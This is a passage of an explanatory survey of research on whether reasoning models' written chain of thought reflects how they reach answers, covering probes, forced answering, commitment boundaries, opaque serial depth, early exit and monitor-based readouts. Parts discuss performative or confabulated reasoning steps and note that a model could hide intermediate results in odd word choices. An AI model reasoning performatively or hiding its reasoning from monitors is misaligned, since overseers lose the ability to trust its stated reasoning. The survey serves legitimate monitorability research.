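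An early answer can also be a rough prior. Anyone can tell that the answer to the pen problem will be a small whole number, and a multiple-choice question narrows the possible answers further. Xu and colleagues found that the final answer was partly readable in the first few tokens on tests of common sense and general knowledge. But these early readings were less accurate on almost all tasks than the answers the model gave when told to respond without reasoning. They conclude that the early signal is a coarse gist of the answer and doesn't come from a worked-out plan. The signal is clearly weaker than a finished answer, though the comparison is not decisive because a probe may recover less than the model holds.

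When the readout was very confident within the first five tokens, Xu and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, skipped reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions this way, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model evidently didn't need the written reasoning on those questions, though it may still have used it when it was there.

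Their study also shows why a probe that seems to reveal a plan can mislead. On Parity, the first hidden states predicted the length of the whole chain of thought. But the model counts the digits one by one, so a longer list produces longer reasoning, and the probe only needed to read the list's length. On a task where the number of steps depended on the path between two points in a network, the early states predicted the length of the reasoning poorly.

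The model may also compute the early answer and never use it. This sounds wasteful, but Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can produce it. They divide the training signal that shapes a piece of information at a given position into three parts:

- Direct learning strengthens information that helps predict the very next token.
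- Pre-caching strengthens information that later positions will look up through attention.
- Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A computation that pays off at one position therefore also runs at others, where it may serve no purpose.

Researchers tested this on small transformers. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated the most frequent token from the first. Knowing which token is most frequent so far doesn't help predict random tokens, yet probes could identify it during the random half. The probes did much worse when the researchers trained models in a way that blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing.

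They also examined a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares irrelevant to the next move, circuit sharing seems to have contributed most to what the model represented (95% interval 2.9 to 9.9, in the study's units), pre-caching contributed less (0.6 to 3.1), and direct learning had no clear effect. A language model that has learned to do sums wherever they are useful might likewise compute 9 at the end of the question, even though no later computation uses it.

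Larger models seem to prepare more for later tokens. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compared ordinary models with ones whose training gave no credit for storing information for later positions. It found little of this storage, called pre-caching, in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones. How far ahead models prepare also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before each token was informative mainly about the next few tokens when models generated strings from a grammar, but about much more distant tokens when they had to find a path. A lead of 12 tokens may therefore be normal on one task but remarkable on another, so researchers need a baseline for each task.

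Late in the reasoning, a model's hidden states can also track a problem without affecting the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* measured how much each written step affected the final answer. The effect faded after step 5 of 6 on school maths problems and after steps 9 to 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. The hidden states still reflected the logic of the task about as strongly as before. The evidence for that is mostly a lack of significant differences, which is weaker than showing that nothing changed, but it is consistent with a result being readable from the hidden states but unused.

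### Why a short lead does not prove faithfulness

A model represents each word internally at least one token before writing it, so a model reciting a memorised solution would show a lead of one token at every number without calculating anything.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) shows how easily this signal can be mistaken for evidence of accumulated computation. It trains probes on the hidden state at the token before each marker, such as "Step 4", to tell which step the model has reached. In the deeper layers, accuracy is near its ceiling for steps 3, 4 and 5. The paper argues that these states reflect the computation accumulated so far rather than surface formatting. But the model is about to write "Step 4", and "Step 3" already appears in its text. Either fact could be enough for the probe to identify the step.

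Copying can hide an answer that the model settled on early. Suppose the question mentions that a friend got 9. The model could write steps that lead to 9, then use attention at position 35 to copy the number from the question. A readout that examines only the latest token would measure a lead of one, even though the answer shaped all the earlier steps. A readout that includes the question's tokens could instead overstate the lead, because it will detect 9 immediately whether or not the model ever relies on it.

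A short lead may also come from a weak readout. Before concluding that 9 was absent at position 0, researchers have to show that their readout would have detected it, for instance by testing the readout on problems that the model can certainly solve without writing out steps.

### What timing needs besides

Determining whether the text is post hoc still requires causal evidence about what determines the final answer. Researchers could stop the model after its first step, change the written 42 to 45 and let it continue. If the answer depends on the text, the model should then write 45 − 15 = 30 and 30 ÷ 3 = 10. If the answer was already fixed, the model should still answer 9.

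An answer of 9 would not be conclusive, because the model still has access to the question and may have corrected the mistake. So the researchers also need to change the early internal answer without changing the text. They could take the signal for 8 from a run in which 18 pens were removed and insert it in place of the signal for 9. If the early answer controls the outcome, the model should then output 8. The insertion must change only the part of the hidden state that represents the answer. If it also carries over the number 18, the model may solve a different problem.

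To call a chain of thought post hoc, researchers would need to show that the answer appears inside the model earlier than it would if the model were merely about to write it, that this answer stops changing early, and that the final answer matches it even when the written steps point to a different one. If a chain of thought is faithful, changing a written step should change the answer in the way the step implies. Even that would not prove the text complete, since the model could follow every written step and also rely on a hint that it never mentions.

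*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a chain of thought may improve answers: the model uses the written steps, its hidden states do the reasoning, or the extra tokens allow more computation. Most studies test one of these explanations without comparing it with the others. The paper calls for experiments that vary text, hidden states and amount of computation separately while keeping overall resource use equal. It concludes that hidden states are the best-supported explanation in ordinary cases, with exceptions where the text or the extra computation matters more.

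### How much a model can compute before writing

For some problems, theory rules out the answer-first pattern, because the model's layers allow only a limited number of serial operations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with $T$ written steps, this number can grow in proportion to $T$. The proof relies on widely believed conjectures about which problems are hard to parallelize.

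A few written steps don't help much. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows, assuming standard conjectures, that a transformer still can't decide whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve more of the problems that have to be done in order.

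Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the limit for actual models. They picture the model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and the two sums combined afterwards. In the same way, adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$. The depth of the function $f_\theta$ that a network computes is

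$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function and $P$ is any path through it. Opaque serial depth is the greatest such depth between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens.

Nobody can search all possible circuits, but any one circuit that works gives an upper bound. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is

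$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 at the maximum length, so a long text adds only 340 to the depth. For the smallest Gemma 3 model the total is 4,490.

Suppose a problem needs a million operations that have to happen in order. The 27-billion-parameter model can do at most 11,662 of them per pass, so it would need at least 86 passes, and therefore at least 85 tokens between the question and the answer. The real number would be much higher, because no model uses all its depth for one calculation. Those tokens must also carry information to later passes, which a row of identical dots could not do. On problems like this, the model has to use what it writes, although in principle it could encode its results in odd word choices instead of stating them.

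The pen problem is far below this limit. Its three sums would fit many times over into a depth of several thousand, so theory allows all four timing patterns. How much models can do in practice without writing has to be measured. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can handle tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every year. These tasks correspond to about 1,500 tokens of written reasoning by an older OpenAI model, o3-mini. The later estimate for GPT-6 Astra is far above that trend. As models become able to do more tasks without writing, there are more tasks on which a model could settle the answer before it writes out the steps.

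The limit also depends on architecture and on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that depth grows in proportion to text length in recurrent networks, which pass an internal state directly from each token to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a stretch of text and revises it over as many as 48 rounds. If the drafts are unreadable, the upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. The ratio falls to 1.1 if the drafts are readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses the harder case of models that reason in discrete tokens that do not correspond to any natural language. One definition it considers would give these models as low a depth as models that reason in ordinary words, even though a reader could not understand their reasoning.

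### What carries over from the brain

Decoding over time works almost the same way in a language model. Researchers can train a probe at one position and test it at all the others, as King and Dehaene did with moments in a brain recording. For the two routes, this might show that the 9 at position 0 and the 9 at position 35 have different patterns. Researchers can also test the probe across the model's layers.

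Selective influence also applies to language models. The box could hold 14 rows of 3 pens instead of 7 rows of 6, which makes the first product harder but leaves it at 42, so the later results do not change. If the model relies on the written steps, the harder product should affect only the first step, where 42 might emerge at a later layer or the model might get it wrong more often. If the model does all three sums in its layers before writing, the early 9 should also emerge later or become less reliable.

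Measuring and intervening are much easier in a language model than in a brain. Time in a model comes in exact units, layers and tokens, and researchers can repeat a run exactly. *Therefore I am. I Think* uses this repeatability by generating the reasoning first, then passing the finished text through the model once to collect all the hidden states. Each state is the same as when the model first wrote that token, because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. Researchers can also overwrite a single vector at one layer and one position, whereas a magnetic pulse disturbs a whole patch of cortex. A careless replacement may still put the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

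Timing is harder to interpret in a language model than in the brain study, because the typists could not see what they had typed, while a language model takes in each token it writes. Once the model has written 42, a probe that finds 42 may be detecting the input rather than the model's own calculation. Even the onset of 9 is open to doubt after position 24, because a powerful probe could do the division itself using the written 27.

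### Stage and timing models applied to language models

The simplest comparison with human timing uses total length. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, measuring people's response times in milliseconds and the models' reasoning in tokens. The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. This suggests that similar problems are hard for people and models. But a token count, like a reaction time, is one number per problem, so it can't show when each step happened or whether the model needed all those tokens.

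*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the text itself into stages, using a scheme adapted from one that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving maths problems aloud. GPT-5 labelled 410,991 sentences by 15 models as reading, analysing, planning, exploring, implementing (carrying out calculations), verifying, monitoring or answering. Its labels matched human ones 86% of the time on a test set. Reading and analysing were most common at the start, implementing in the middle and verifying towards the end. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used 36% of its tokens for implementing, compared with 64% for Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model.

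*Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the neuroscience because it also models how long each activity lasts. The researchers labelled spans of text by activity, such as deriving or verifying, and marked brief events within them, such as a failed attempt. In 5,142 fully labelled traces, the chance of switching activity depended on how long the current one had lasted. On one set of reasoning tasks, the chance of switching rose from 7.6% after one segment of text to 13.5% after 9 to 16 segments. On very hard expert questions, it fell from 54.3% to 7.2%. The fall may partly reflect a mixture of traces, since those with short spans drop out early. Failed attempts came just before a switch 36.7% of the time, against 11.8% at comparable points without one.

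The results of Karpov and colleagues suggest that reasoning text needs a semi-Markov model, like the one Anderson's group used on brain scans, in which the chance of leaving a stage can vary with how long the stage has lasted. In an ordinary Markov model, that chance stays the same. They also found that language models returned to an earlier activity in 78.2% of the traces, so a stage model with a fixed order would fit badly. But all the labels describe text, which could go through the same stages even if the language model had solved the problem before writing.

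In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) measure time inside the model by layer depth instead of token position. They asked models questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what the capital of Illinois is (Springfield, though people may think it is Chicago). At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute the log-odds of the right answer over the wrong one. One measure, time to decision, is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. Another, change of mind, is the largest lead the wrong answer had before then. If the log-odds over four layers were −2, −1, 0.5 and 3, the time to decision would be layer 3 and the change of mind would be 2.

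Hu and colleagues found that on the capitals task, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one later. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one. Across several tasks, measures taken over the layers improved predictions of human accuracy, response times, typing patterns and mouse movements, compared with the model's final probabilities alone. The reversals are the most useful finding for faithfulness because they show that, even within a single pass, a readable answer may not be the final one.

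Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, use both clocks. They measure how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens and between neighbouring layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}}[t,\ell] = \lVert h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell-1)} \rVert.$$

They then average the movement between tokens, giving more weight to the layers where the state changes most:

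$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=2}^{N} \sum_{\ell} W[t,\ell]\, \Delta_{\text{time}}[t,\ell].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens written, and the weights $W$ are a softmax of $\Delta_{\text{layer}}$ over the layers. In reasoning models, the score tended to be higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones, especially in maths and science. The difference was smaller in subjects such as history and law, and in models not trained to reason. On one maths test, the score still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it measured more than length.

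The score measures how much the hidden states move but not what they contain, so it can't show when any result first appears. It may also depend partly on the wording, since a varied passage probably moves the states more than a repetitive one. Furuya and Tanimura stretch traces of different lengths to a common scale so that they can compare them on a map of layers and tokens. This brings back the blurring that Anderson's method was designed to avoid.

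The models most similar to that method are switching models, which assume that the hidden states follow different rules in different unobserved regimes. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 40,000 pairs of successive sentences. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variation in the next state, and a model with four regimes explained 68% on new traces. This supports the idea that the states change in several distinct ways, but it does not show that the researchers' suggested names for these patterns, such as answer synthesis, are accurate.

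Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, compared the regimes with the written steps. They compressed the hidden state at the end of sentence $t$ to a short vector $z_t$ and fitted

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the current regime, $A$ and $b$ are the rule for that regime, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Another language model labelled each sentence with a reasoning stage, and different stages tended to fall into different regimes. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the model predicted worse than a single linear rule, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. Nudging an ordinary model towards the dynamics of its reasoning-trained version also helped it solve some problems. These were problems that it had consistently failed, however, so any change could only improve its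 score.

Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, report the opposite result. They fitted switching models to 997 maths solutions by a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and found that the regimes agreed with labelled phases by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regimes followed the position in the text and the type of token. The conflict may come partly from how each team compressed the hidden states. Gupta and Kumar found that the standard method, principal component analysis, discards the directions that distinguish the phases, and Harrasse and colleagues used a different method for most of their work. But the hidden state at the end of a sentence also carries information used to predict the next word. If a checking step usually begins with "Wait", a regime could match that step only because it tracks the opening word.

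Two other approaches link internal states to kinds of written step. Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues, in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe reasoning as movement among six states and report recovering them from the model's hidden states. Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, group the layers of each written step into regimes and estimate which kind of step comes next. In one model, a set-up step was followed by another set-up step 80% of the time when it ended in one regime, and 35% of the time when it ended in a different one. Some of their other estimates are exactly 0% or 100%, so they may rest on few examples.

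None of these models of hidden states gives its stages an explicit distribution of durations. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fits hidden semi-Markov stages to a language model's hidden states and aligns them with its written steps. Such a study could begin, as Fincham and colleagues did, by testing the method on a task with known boundaries. It would need hidden states from every token, since states taken only at the ends of sentences can't show a stage starting before its sentence does. It would also need several wordings of the same calculation. If the stage boundaries moved with the punctuation and not with the arithmetic, the method would be measuring the timing of the text rather than of the computation.

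## When the final answer becomes readable in benchmark reasoning

Most timing studies of language models track only the final answer. Three studies from 2026 track it through the reasoning that open models write on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). All three find that the answer is often recoverable well before the reasoning ends. But they read out the answer in different ways and define "early" differently, and each measure has weaknesses that affect how its results can be interpreted.

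### A probe, a forced answer and a monitor

Goodfire compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux has 5,280 usable questions from 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

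One method was an attention probe, which pools the hidden states of all the tokens so far. After $T$ tokens it computes

$$z = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, W_v h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(w_q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(w_q \cdot h_s)}.$$

Here $W_v$ turns each hidden state $h_t$ into a score for each of the four options, and $w_q$ determines the token's weight $a_t$. Suppose three tokens give option B scores of 0, 1 and 6, with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The pooled score for B is then 5.45, nearly all of it from the third token. The researchers trained the probe on traces cut off at random points so it would learn to predict the final answer from any amount of reasoning.

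The readout can place its weight on any earlier token. This does little harm to estimates of onset, because the information was already there when the model processed that token. It is a bigger problem for estimates of commitment, because if one early token carries most of the weight, the readout can stay steady while the model's later hidden states move towards another option.

The probe could also compute part of the answer itself, although it can't compute much because it only adds up weighted scores. Goodfire tested this by training the same probe on random labels, which gave 28.24% accuracy, close to chance. This control shows little, because a probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions however powerful it was.

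For forced answering, the researchers closed the reasoning early, began the answer for the model and read off its probabilities for the four letters. The third method was a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and predicted which answer the model was heading toward. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction. These instructions stop the monitor from using its own knowledge, but they also make it less likely to name an answer. The probe has to pick an option, so it is right a quarter of the time by luck, whereas the monitor can decline. This difference accounts for part of any early gap between them.

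### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the monitor was less accurate at first and caught up later. On GPQA, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. To summarise this contrast, Goodfire's researchers smoothed the accuracy curves, measured how steeply each rose in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other methods.

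| Model | Test | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These rates measure the difference between the two slopes, not the size of the gap between the curves. If the probe is right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor climbs steadily from 10% to 90%, the slopes differ by 0.8. If the monitor instead stays at 50%, the slopes are the same, even though the text lags behind the probe throughout. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA means that the two curves rose at nearly the same rate, with the probe still somewhat ahead.

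Goodfire concludes that models reason genuinely on hard questions and performatively on easy ones. R1's results fit this conclusion very well, but GPT-OSS's fit it less well, since its rate on GPQA is more than half its rate on MMLU. The GPT-OSS probe, which was trained on MMLU, also transferred poorly to GPQA, with an accuracy of 50.74% compared with 67.77% for the R1 probe. But a weak probe can't explain the whole GPQA rate, because forced answering, which uses no probe, gave a rate of 0.185.

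The researchers also tested four smaller models distilled from R1, which means they were trained on its outputs. Averaged over the whole trace, the probe's accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.38% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.41% for the one with 32 billion, while R1 itself reached 87.98%. Goodfire attributes this to larger models being able to recall more of the answers, whereas smaller ones have to work them out. That seems plausible, and the gap between probe and monitor early in the reasoning was also smaller in the small models. However, the probes failed on most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, possibly because their training was unstable. The trend also comes from MMLU alone, since GPQA was too hard for the small models.

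### Do reconsiderations come before or after internal shifts?

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, that's wrong". The probe's prediction should shift before these words if they report a change that has already happened inside the model, and after them if writing them causes the change. Either order would link the words to a real change, but a reconsideration with no shift nearby may be performative.

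Goodfire had the monitor mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The researchers defined an internal shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and looked for marked steps within ten steps of each shift.

Goodfire concludes that shifts and written reconsiderations have no consistent order. When R1 answered MMLU questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, and there was little sign of the reverse order. This pattern disappeared on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the paper's main text reports that the written reconsideration came first on both tests, but an appendix reports that on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. Both could be true if shifts and reconsiderations cluster together, so that each predicts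 the other. The trends also changed substantially with the size of the window and of the shift.

The pooled probe may also have obscured the order of events. After a model switches answers, the probe still gives some weight to tokens from before the switch, so its readout may change late. Some written reconsiderations would then appear to come before internal shifts that they actually followed.

The evidence is better for whole traces. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. These roughly twofold differences are too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts.

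One of Goodfire's examples shows why an early, confident readout doesn't mean the model has committed to an answer. R1 had to predict what some short Python code would print. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1 noted that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different option.

### The commitment boundary

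Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the single sentence at which the answer settles. They used forced answering after every sentence: they closed the reasoning, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its leading answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

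$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Suppose confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning, then 0.25, 0.22, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first through fifth sentences. The largest rise is 0.63, at the third sentence, so the boundary is 60% of the way through the reasoning.

Even pure noise has a largest rise, but this one looks like a real event because it is so large. In GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller version of Goodfire's model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence also stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels.

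The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. On tests of maths, logic and science, Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict Goodfire. But they dropped every trace for questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. The model is most likely to have an answer ready from the start on those questions, so the filter probably removed much of the difference between easy and hard questions. They also dropped traces in which a wrong answer began with the same token as the final one, which removed more than half of Gemma's traces on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

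Before the boundary, the model's most probable answer was often different from its final one. In GPT-OSS 20B's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, these interim guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces that contained them averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces without them. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly produced the same wrong guesses. This is good evidence that the model uses the early part of the reasoning to work out its answer.

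Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on AIME by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
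|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed the later numbers, the model still had all of the correct earlier working. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later check to help it recover. Corrupting the early part and leaving the rest in place would have been useful. Changing half of the later numbers also changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was still using that text.

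The boundary also doesn't depend on whether the text has already stated the answer. If the third sentence in the example was "So each child gets 9", the model became confident as it wrote the answer, and the rest of the trace checked what was already written. Such a check may be redundant, but it isn't post hoc reasoning. Steady confidence doesn't show whether the check was empty, since a real check that confirmed the answer would also leave confidence steady.

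### What forced answering measures

Forced answering can make an answer appear earlier than the model actually reached it, because the model may work it out only after the inserted prompt. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may also push a model to commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept considering.

Forcing a model to answer early can also make its answer seem to become available later than it did. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, forced three versions of the open model Olmo 3 to answer at different points while adding four-digit and six-digit numbers. Their answers were often correct before any reasoning, mostly wrong after the first few steps, and correct again near the end. When a sum is cut off halfway, the model may give one of the partial results it has written, even if its hidden states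 still contain enough information for the full answer.

Dalton counted an answer as committed at a given point in the reasoning only if it was correct there and at every later point. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces met this standard for any pairing of the model that wrote the reasoning and the model that answered. At the 80% point, the maximum was 44.4%. Dalton argues that Goodfire's early readouts therefore don't show that a model has settled on its answer. That is right, but the standard is strict, because a single wrong answer near the end delays commitment and traces that end in a wrong answer never reach it.

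The cut may not work as intended. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish reasoning, and researchers insert it to make them stop. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that some models keep reasoning after the inserted marker and later write a second one. The 32-billion-parameter model QwQ did so on 22.8% or 33.9% of questions, depending on the rule for choosing the cut, while Qwen3-14B did so on less than 3%. One of the distilled R1 models never kept reasoning after a natural ending, but did so about 40% of the time when the cut removed at least nine-tenths of the reasoning.

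Goodfire allowed only one token for the answer, which left no room for the model to keep reasoning first. Scalena and colleagues allowed up to 64 tokens, but the first had to begin the answer. Even so, the finding suggests that a marker alone doesn't always switch a model from reasoning to answering, so a forced answer may reflect an unfinished calculation.

### Stopping early

If the answer is already settled, a system can stop the model and save the remaining tokens. This is called early exit, and it also tests whether the rest of the reasoning was necessary. Goodfire stopped R1 when the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. The paper reports that this saved 80% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Goodfire's own web summary gives a lower saving at the same confidence level:

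| Test | Model | Accuracy relative to full reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 67.7% |
| MMLU | GPT-OSS 120B | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 100.8% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS 120B | 98.2% | 26.1% |

Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when a model had reached its final answer. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS 20B at the first such signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

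These results show that much of the text is unnecessary for scoring well on the benchmark, but not that the answer was already fixed when the model stopped. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. R1's 100.8% on GPQA means that it answered at least one question correctly with early exit that it got wrong with full reasoning.

The savings can also be smaller than they appear, because a model that writes the answer itself after the cut may continue its reasoning there. Koh and colleagues increased a distilled R1 model's attention to the inserted marker, which mostly stopped it from reasoning further. On the MATH-500 questions where it had previously continued reasoning, its accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had been helping.

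### Agreement between the text and the readout

Of the three, only Li and colleagues compare the readout with the point at which the text states the answer. Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of reasoning steps at which the readout and the text either both have the correct answer or both lack it. The convergence timing gap is how many steps before the text the readout reaches the answer.

The following five-step solution to the pen problem shows how both measures work. It uses two invented sets of readout probabilities for the correct answer, 9, and the study's threshold of 0.3.

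| Step | Text | Answer stated? | Readout A | Readout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The box holds 7 × 6 = 42 pens. | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Someone takes out 15. | No | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | That leaves 27. | No | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 27 ÷ 3 = 9. | Yes | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Each child gets 9. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Readout A passes the threshold at step 2, and the text states the answer at step 4, so the timing gap is 2 steps. Readout A matches the text at steps 1, 4 and 5, which gives a BCA of 3/5, or 0.6. Readout B never passes the threshold, but it matches the text at steps 1, 2 and 3, so its BCA is also 0.6. A low BCA can mean that the answer was present before the text stated it, or that the readout missed an answer the text had stated.

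Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the mean BCA was 0.619, but it varied widely.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Lowest model | Highest model | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Finding a path through linked facts | 0.044 | 0.365 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 0.128 | 0.916 | 0.52 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths | 0.526 | 0.738 | 0.61 |
| PrOntoQA | Formal logic | 0.495 | 0.914 | 0.68 |
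| BBH Logical Deduction | Ordering objects from clues | 0.486 | 0.871 | 0.72 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following swaps | 0.508 | 0.896 | 0.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.695 | 0.812 | 0.78 |

On MMLU-Pro, four models scored about 0.9 and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. This gap looks more like an artefact of measurement than a difference in how the models reason. On this benchmark, the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the readout. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues count the answer as stated once its wording appears anywhere in the text, and a model may mention every option before choosing one.

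The high score on GPQA may also come partly from questions the model got wrong. The readout tracks the correct answer, so if a model gets a question wrong and never mentions that answer, it can be absent from both the readout and the text at every step, which counts as agreement. In a side experiment on 40 GPQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B got none right and Qwen 3.5 9B got 10% right. Their BCA scores on GPQA were 0.779 and 0.773.

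BCA also poorly predicts how often models settle early. Across 56 model-benchmark pairs, its correlation with the share of traces in which the readout passed the threshold by the halfway point was 0.05. The same study reports that low agreement is associated with a more useful chain of thought, but this association depends on ProsQA. Excluding that benchmark changes the correlation from −0.42 to +0.09.

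Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid the problem with wrong answers by tracking the answer that the model goes on to give. For yes-or-no questions, they compute

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where each probability is the one the model assigns to writing that verdict next. The model has committed once $\delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88, and doesn't switch sides before the verdict appears. On simple arithmetic questions, Qwen3-4B committed an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict, though the last part of any such lead may be no more than an imminent-mention signal. In eight cases the model committed early to a wrong answer, which a readout of the correct answer would have missed.

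### Five kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues sort the mismatches between text and readout into five types. Their detectors fired 168,302 times.

| Type | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch during which the readout barely changes | 58.0% |
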